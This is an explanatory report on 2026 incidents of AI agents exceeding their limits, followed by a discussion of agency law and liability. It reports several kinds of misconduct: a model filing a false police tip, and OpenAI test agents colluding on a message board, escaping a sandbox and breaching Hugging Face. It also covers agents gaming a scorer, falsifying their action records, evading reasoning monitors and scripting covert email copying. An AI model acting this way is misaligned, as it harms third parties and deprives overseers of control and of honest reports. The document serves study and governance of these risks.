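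The agent's attempts to look harmless show that it had information about how people would react to malicious code, so it did not simply lack the norm. It may still have misread the situation. An agent in an exercise on a simulated network could take a maintainer for a character in the exercise, whom it could deceive without harming anyone, and could see covering its tracks as part of the game. AISI's evidence on this is mixed. Its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", but this does not establish what the agent took them to be.

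To test whether a model misbehaved because it thought it was in a simulation, researchers can change what it is told about its situation and watch what it does. Anthropic did so for a different incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real outside system during a test. Its researchers edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This suggests that confusion about what was real does not fully explain the original attack.

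This suggests that Mythos 5 can override a norm, but it does not prove that it did so in AISI's test, because the incidents involved different tasks. A model that continues an edited record also has its own earlier steps in front of it, and may carry on with a plan it would not have started if it had been given the facts from the beginning. Anthropic pointed out that its models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. That rules out some of the worst interpretations, but the maintainer would have been just as badly off if the agent had deceived people for the sake of an exercise.

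### A false tip about a murder

An Anthropic model sent false information to the police with much less effort than AISI's agent put into its deception. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

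The police statement and Anthropic's report agree on the main facts. In an automated process, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms. The police site marked the model's tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Even without the filter, a person would have reviewed the tip before anyone acted on it.

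Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic has ended the process that produced the tip and added another check to its tests.

This case looks most like a misreading. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces a CBS News extract in which Anthropic said the model seemed to have been "producing example content for the task" and not trying to mislead anyone. The blank contact fields fit this explanation, although the rule against entering personal data would also explain them. A false tip would have served no larger goal, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model tried to hide what it did.

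The misreading is still serious because the situation was not obscure. A temporary worker testing web forms would see that the page concerned a real killing and would not press the button, or would at least ask first. Nobody would think to tell them not to invent a witness. The instructions listed five kinds of action to avoid, and the model did something the list did not cover. A model that can write a convincing witness statement presumably has information about what witness statements are for, but that information did not affect what it did with the form.

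Anthropic attributes most of the unintended behaviour in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). This fits another case in the report, where a model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form, could not use it, and found and submitted the real one. It fits the murder tip poorly, because no restriction stood between the model and its task. More training in when to give up would therefore help with the government form but might not prevent the tip.

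According to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 is also one of the models that blackmail nobody in the company's test with the fictional executive. Despite doing well on that dramatic test, it carelessly lied to the police. The model had information about the executive in the test, but none about the people its tip could have harmed, such as the dead person's family or anyone who happened to match "the description".

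### Counting the incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tries to measure whether agents are breaking norms more often, which a few striking cases cannot show. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre counted an average of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The Centre compared the recent rise to a surge in February.

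To find such incidents for *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre's researchers searched posts on the social network X in which people had shared their exchanges with AI systems. They found nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system acted against its user's intentions, or behaved covertly or deceptively. "Loss of control" is therefore a broad label here, and can cover an agent that deletes a file against orders even if its operator stops it a moment later. Many of the cases are far less serious than the attack on the open-source project.

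The new peak is only slightly higher than the old one. If both figures cover 30 days, they correspond to these totals:

To 7 August: 11.3 × 30 = 339 incidents

March peak: 10.5 × 30 = 315 incidents

Chance could easily produce a gap of 24. If incidents were independent and the true rate had not changed, two such totals would typically differ by about 26. Real reports come in clusters, which makes larger gaps likely even without any change in how agents behave. The figures therefore support the claim that reports returned to a high level in the summer, but not that agents became worse between March and August.

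Wider use of agents could raise the count by itself. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and people report 10 incidents. If agents later carry out two million tasks a day and people report 12, the count has risen by a fifth, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million to 6. The number of agents in use grew quickly in early 2026. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Nobody has published a reliable daily total of agents' tasks, so nobody can turn the Centre's count into a rate.

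Publicity also leads to more posts about incidents. Someone whose agent deletes a folder may ignore it in a quiet month but post a screenshot when rogue agents are in the news. The 30 days to 7 August included the attack on Hugging Face and much of the coverage that followed. Posts can be jokes, exaggerations or advertisements, and a screenshot rarely includes everything the user told the agent beforehand. As with Andrew's question to the gym agent, the missing part may show whether the agent acted unasked.

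Other errors make the count too low. People report only what they notice and choose to share, and companies may not disclose internal incidents. The false murder tip dates from 18 July, within the period of the record count, but Anthropic did not find it until late September. Successful deception would be the least likely to appear, because a person fooled by an agent does not know to report it.

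METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a better idea of severity, although it does not measure frequency either. METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning steps to avoid detection or hide what it did. These scores separate careless acts from deliberate ones more clearly than a daily total can. METR found 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if somebody applied it.

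## Have agents gone beyond the limits their operators set?

METR thinks routine monitoring could catch every incident on its list, but that depends on how people respond to alerts. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents taking a hacking test. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the test and decided not to stop it. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so nobody was in a better position to correct them.

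### The test and the breach

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives details of a software vulnerability and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test in a sandbox but switched off the filters that normally block such work, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated so often in METR's software tasks, and an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

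OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all fetched software from the same internal package store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some 95 per cent of those ran on the research model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never exchanged messages this way. If there were 20,000, about 6 per cent did.

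The agents got out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with passwords and access keys left exposed online. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that users download.

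| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
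| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the store and resumed tests |
| 8 July | Got online again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert |
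| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and stopped the test |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach |

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted, mainly because they measure different things. Hugging Face first said the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend", and 11 July was a Saturday. Its later technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July. METR's account supports Hugging Face's longer figure. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, 57 and a half hours later.

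Hugging Face also recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which began early on 9 July and spanned about four and a half days, including preparations outside the company's systems. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, gives the same number of actions but ends the period on 16 July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and published its disclosure on 16 July.

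### Why the alarms did not stop it

In Wiener's terms, OpenAI's staff noticed several faults in time to stop the machine, but understood too little of what they saw. A hacking test is supposed to make agents attack things, so signs of an attack were easy to mistake for the test working. In early July, staff repaired the flaw that had given agents control of the package store, and the rebuild erased the message board. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and by 8 July there was a new board.

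Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts in hindsight that some could have led it to respond earlier.

OpenAI discovered its own responsibility almost by accident. On 17 July, it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

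Hugging Face noticed sooner and ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

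The attack had already weakened at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but does not know what it was. The attack might have gone further if they had kept running.

The surviving agents resisted little when Hugging Face cancelled their access. Some recorded that a key had stopped working, and one decided to wait in case the service was only overloaded. The chess robot, by contrast, protects its off-switch. But stopping an agent did not remove the keys and code it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from earlier intrusions and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. OpenAI's responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents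 had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Shoch and Hupp had the same trouble working out where their worm was still running.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A change to the rules may matter more, because an earlier alert would not have helped if staff had again let the test continue. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

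### What the agents were after

Hugging Face believed that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which calls the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. METR agrees that the agents were cheating but concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

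Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, because the vulnerability they had to use did not lead to the flag. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the vulnerability. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected a second check, in which a scorer would read the record of each agent's work and reject any flag obtained any other way. Agents that had already seen their flags thought this would count against them even if they later staged a convincing attack. The agents' word for this was "poisoned". They set out to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other tests on Hugging Face would show them how.

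OpenAI had never set up this second check, so nobody was enforcing the rule that the agents broke into another company to get around. According to METR, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

Soares and colleagues had warned that a penalty for deception gives an agent a reason to look for deceptions the penalty misses. These agents believed there was such a penalty, and they looked for ways around it by researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, and all the false entries it noticed were small, obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning about this always concerned the automated scorer, not people, though a false record would also mislead a person reading it.

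METR's explanation of the motive is probably better than Hugging Face's, because METR had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from traces of the attack. But METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

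Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry would cover. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked.

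### Peer pressure among agents

Few people were watching these agents as they worked, but the agents put social pressure on one another. They developed conventions for claiming a piece of shared work, vetoing a plan or asking others to hold off. The agent that had set up the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then handed out hundreds of assignments. Others acted as recruiters and persuaded agents to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances of passing. One recruiter argued that an agent whose score was already spoiled had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others.

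When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, by METR's count, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the board's research and were inclined to help their peers.

The LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and refused to take part.

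Social pressure made the agents on the message board behave worse, whereas the worry about insulated agents assumes it would make them behave better. This happened because everyone applying the pressure wanted to cheat on the same test, and nobody there spoke for Hugging Face. Groups of people can also behave this way, but their members usually have to explain themselves at some point to somebody outside the group.

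### The agents' share of the blame

OpenAI made the breach much more likely by giving agents impossible tasks. In all its attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

Unsolved: 93 ÷ 198 = 0.470

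Solved: 7 ÷ 700 = 0.010

OpenAI also gave the agents a shared package store and let some of them run for days. Agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made it more likely to do similar things later. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model. Wiener's learning checkers program similarly adjusted its play towards whatever had won before.

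After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym when it had ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. In some conditions, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI's own measurement holds up, ordinary customers are much less exposed than the incident suggests. It also means that the model's restraint depended heavily on its instructions, which a developer may leave out for a test or an operator may change.

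The agents didn't have to attack Hugging Face. They could have reported that their tasks were impossible, as many of them had already concluded. The instructions said that only the intended vulnerability would count, and the agents discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways round it. The human errors gave them the motive and the opportunity, but don't explain why so many went ahead after recognising that they shouldn't. Of the incidents described so far, this is the clearest case of agents exploiting vulnerabilities that nobody had asked them to touch.

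### Cases at other developers

The Chinese technology company Alibaba had met a similar problem on a smaller scale while training a programming agent called ROME. Its researchers reported in *Let It Flow* (2025) that the agent had tried to use the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks did not require it. A firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, and identified the agent only after comparing the alerts with their training records. Mining looks like the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted, but nobody has shown that the agent had any use for the money.

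Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the company had misconfigured the tests and that the incidents went back to April, about three months before the disclosure. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

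Because of the misconfiguration, Anthropic's models could reach real systems and had some reason to think that everything they encountered was part of an exercise. But the company's experiment with an edited record showed that Mythos 5 may keep attacking even when it has better evidence that the target is real. Stopping the test does not remove software that is already on other people's computers.

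METR found dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Reports of these incidents need careful reading because some come from competitors. In October, for example, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

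Simulated attacks allow a fairer comparison between models because each model can be tested under the same conditions. The Next Web reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's security filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs in a wholly simulated environment, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, reaching targets outside its task through software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

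The newer model's rate is more than four times as high, but it was not necessarily four times as willing to attack, because the figures count only completed attacks. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and one succeeds in 75 per cent of its attempts and the other in 15 per cent. Their completion rates would be 30 and 6 per cent, even though they tried equally often. The distinction makes little difference to a possible victim, but it matters to a developer, because training a model not to attack outsiders is a different task from blocking its access to them.

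### Incidents that came to light late

In September, OpenAI began using a new framework to disclose incidents in which agents exceeded their operators' limits. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first batch, and OpenAI added four more incidents in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months. People had no chance to intervene in those cases.

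California's lawsuit claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these cases public. It also alleges that agents got into a foreign government's databases of health information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the disclosures that followed the summer's events. The lawsuit's allegations are untested in court. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Even if the figure of 80 is right, it is a poor measure of severity, because it could include both a blocked attempt and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

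Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports on an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. A few weeks earlier, after its working memory was reset, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts or sent any email, and the incident did no known damage. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads.

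If that suspicion is right, a safety measure caused the behaviour. No misconfiguration is known to have prompted it. The agent never ran the scripts. It may have abandoned the plan, or the scripts may never have been a plan. No one had to intervene, but people could not say with confidence why it had happened, which makes it hard to know whether a repair has worked.

### Pauses and new releases

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier parts of its own training for several weeks.

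On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had announced another pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

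That pause has almost certainly ended. California alleges in its complaint that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. California is OpenAI's opponent in court, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a restart, but later events also suggest that work resumed. By late November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra with results from new tests on agent tasks, and had arranged for METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run.

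The pauses are evidence that a developer can stop its models once it decides to. The way the September pause ended is less reassuring, because OpenAI both set the condition for ending it and judged whether that condition had been met. If the complaint is right about the dates, OpenAI made that judgment within a week of promising extra safeguards. That is enough time to tighten network controls but probably not to retrain a model.

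In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault and acted on it before customers had the model.

It is harder to say whether the replacement fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1's release, because the reported comparisons are with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

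In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had made those monitors a main part of its response to the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz concedes that monitors can still catch some attempts by following a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI claims that its present system would have caught the July attack early, but the models in that attack made little effort to hide their reasoning.

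Outside assessors may provide another check. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models during training and internal use. Apollo will judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

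## Can law, reputation and incentives restrain an AI agent?

California sued OpenAI over its runaway agents. It could not have sued the agents themselves, which had no money, licence or reputation to lose. Some writers reply that this reflects present institutions, which people can change. Companies are not human either, but lawmakers long ago made it possible to sue them and take their money, and managers run them with that in mind. Perhaps lawmakers could do something similar for software. Whether that would work depends on what a law or an incentive could act on inside an agent, or on the people around the agent.

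### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the general form of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. In their theory, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, the principal, as a chief executive acts for shareholders. The agent knows more about the work than the principal can check, and may want something different. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applied this theory to AI, together with agency law, the rules that courts have developed for such relationships.

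In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user cannot watch every sale and has not said which methods are acceptable. The user also cannot be sure whose interests the agent serves, or whether it has passed part of the job to other programs or hired people.

Employers facing the same problem use pay, monitoring, dismissal and legal penalties. Suppose an employee could gain $500 by cheating a customer and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. A penalty of $10,000 is enough to deter anyone who does the sum:

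Expected penalty: 0.10 × $10,000 = $1,000, which is more than the $500 gain

An AI agent has no bank account, so a fine costs it nothing. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that robots maximise whatever people program them to maximise, which need not be money. A developer could train an agent to value money of its own, but the agent would then have a reason to overcharge its operator, which is the kind of conflict of interest that agency law exists to deal with. Similarly, an agent that valued its freedom might fear confinement, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

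Dismissal is also a much weaker deterrent for an agent than for an employee. An employee who is dismissed loses income and has to explain the matter to the next employer. Switching an agent off prevents further harm, but the threat of being switched off does not influence an agent that places no value on continuing to run. Kolt adds that an operator who relies on an agent for something important may not be able to do without it. Reputation, which Schneier counted among the things that restrain even sociopaths, works mainly through the developer. An operator can replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy.

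Monitoring is the one remedy that is in some ways easier to apply to software than to people. An agent can record every step it takes, and researchers can put it in the same situation a thousand times, which no employer can do with an employee. But an agent may record far more than anyone has time to read. Kolt cites three other legal scholars who saw a contradiction in asking people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. A second AI could read the whole record, though it might have the same faults as the first. Somebody also has to act on the problems that monitoring finds, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

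Kolt thought that AI agents often fail through incompetence, whereas human agents tend to fail through disloyalty. A customer-service agent that misstates its company's policy fails through incompetence, and perhaps the agent that sent the false murder tip did too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to call incompetent, because they recognised that the attack was unethical. Incentives are supposed to deal with this kind of failure.

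### Agency law without a person

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties, so software does not qualify. Kolt therefore offers agency law as a guide for lawmakers and does not claim that it already covers AI.

Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for harm that an agent does within its authority, or that the principal later approves. A principal is also liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. The negligence rule is the more useful model for AI, because a similar rule could cover both a developer who trained an agent badly and an operator who gave it too much access.

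The analogy has weaknesses. The negligence rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Agency law also tends to excuse principals who had little control over their agents. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that operators could then escape liability by not controlling their AI programs. Kolt would prefer to hold liable whoever was best able to prevent the harm and has the resources to put it right.

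Agency law also normally gives the agent a reason to refuse an improper order, because an employee who injures someone may have to pay damages personally, even if the employer is liable too. When the agent is software, nobody bears this personal liability. An agent's duty of loyalty mainly protects the principal. An agent could be perfectly loyal to Andrew and still cancel a stranger's booking, so Kolt wants developers and lawmakers to consider people other than the user.

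Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms, then look for engineering that prevents them. One tool is the application programming interface (API), through which one program requests a service from another. If an airline's API has no command for cancelling another passenger's ticket, an agent that uses it can't do so, whatever its motives. Desai and Riedl argue that such limits may be stronger than the discipline the law imposes on people. That is true of a well-made interface, but the gym's software let an agent remove a stranger from a waiting list. The owner of the system the agent uses has to build this protection, since the agent's operator can't.

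### Liability and the flour supplier

An invented case shows what each kind of restraint could do. A baker asks an AI agent to find the cheapest flour. One supplier shows its prices only to registered customers. The agent uses a flaw in the website to get past the login and read the prices, and in the process disables the supplier's ordering system for a day. The supplier loses $8,000. The baker's request was lawful, and she knew nothing about the break-in.

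Existing law settles only some of this. The supplier cannot sue the agent. The baker has probably committed no crime, because computer offences like those in the Morris and gym cases require a person to have intended or known about the unauthorised access. The supplier can sue the baker or the developer for negligence, but would have to prove that one of them took too little care. Courts have not yet decided how much care an operator owes strangers when choosing and supervising an agent. If the supplier claims instead that the agent was a defective product, there is the question of whether an agent is a product or a service, which Wobbrock raised in 1998.

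*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022. In February 2024, a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The ruling suggests that a business cannot disown what its software promises to a customer. It helps the flour supplier less, because the supplier had no dealings with the baker and is complaining about damage rather than a broken promise. A Canadian tribunal's decision also does not bind courts elsewhere.

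If courts did make the baker pay, she might choose her next agent more carefully, unless she was insured. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars at a meeting in Cambridge disagreed about this. Some thought that rules like those that make employers answer for their employees would give businesses enough incentive to be careful. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims. If a safer agent costs the baker $200 more a year and saves her an average of $500 in damages, she has a reason to buy it. But if an insurer pays the damages and charges everyone the same premium, she saves $200 by not buying it. Insurers could charge less for safer agents, but they would need good data on the risks. In cybersecurity, probably the closest comparison, insurance does not seem to have improved people's precautions much.

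The workshop report also mentions cases like the baker's, in which an AI system uses criminal means to carry out an innocent request. Holding the operator fully responsible may be unjust in such cases, but if nobody is held responsible, the supplier bears the loss.

### An agent that obeys the law

A different approach is to build the restraint into the agent. Gabriel and colleagues proposed, as "a plausible starting point", that an AI agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its human user. The baker could not lawfully break into the supplier's website, so her agent would not be allowed to either. It would tell her that the price was unavailable, and the supplier would have no loss to recover.

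*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a legal programme. It proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, and require developers to design agents that refuse to break the law for their principals, at least where the stakes are high. Its main concern is that a government could replace officials, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders, with "AI henchmen" that would obey them. Lawsuits are a weak remedy against governments because legal immunities often protect the state and its staff.

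Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, much as Weld and Etzioni wrote conditions for their planner. Language models can read the statutes themselves. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model can break a law it has correctly described, as Fable 5 did when it called price-fixing illegal and then formed cartels. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not obey the law by default, so developers would have to train them to obey it.

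The law does have advantages over morality for training an agent. Democratically elected legislatures write much of it, it is more precise, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. A critic replying to an earlier online post, *Law-Following AI 1*, objected that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. This is true only if the AI takes everyone's preferences into account. An agent that follows only the baker's preferences might break into the website if she didn't mind, whereas the law also protects the supplier.

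It is less clear what it would mean for software to owe a legal duty. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies such duties as the proposal's central innovation, since agents would have them without the full rights of legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the change to the invention of the corporation. But a corporation that breaches a duty can pay the penalty from its own funds. If an agent owns nothing, its developer or operator must still bear any penalty, and the duty mainly serves as a standard for judging how well they designed or supervised the agent.

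Requiring an agent to obey the law also leaves gaps. Gabriel and colleagues note that the law sometimes doesn't address a situation or is ambiguous about it, for instance when an AI assistant could offer a tailored diagnosis to a user worried about symptoms. In the flour case, the agent might have crashed the website just by loading a public page too often, which may not be illegal. Many computer offences depend on what a person knew, so a developer would have to decide what counts as an agent knowing that a login page is meant to keep it out.

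An agent that obeys the law too strictly could also cause trouble. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators may not have expected some rules to be applied every time. The workshop report concludes that agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. Somebody would then have to decide which laws an agent may bend, and whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose.

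### An agent with something to lose

One bold reply to the worry about insulated agents is to give agents a stake in the legal system. Barnett (2024) argued for this in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that drew on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein.

Matthew Barnett expected some future agents to have goals that people don't share. He argued that such an agent has a strong reason to deceive people or escape if it has no legal way to pursue its goals and people can alter it or switch it off whenever they like. Letting it own property, make contracts and bring legal claims would allow it to pursue its goals openly and give it something to lose by breaking the law. Barnett thought there might be ethical reasons for these rights too, but his main argument was that they would make people safer. He still wanted to keep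 some controls on AI.

His example was an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, people may catch it and shut it down, and then it gets no more paperclips. If it can earn money, it can buy them instead.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared letting AIs own property to ending burglary by handing burglars the money so that they no longer need to sneak around. He argued that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for ways to get it. An AI that wants paperclips would get more of them if it could own property, but it might get even more if it also committed crimes that went undetected.

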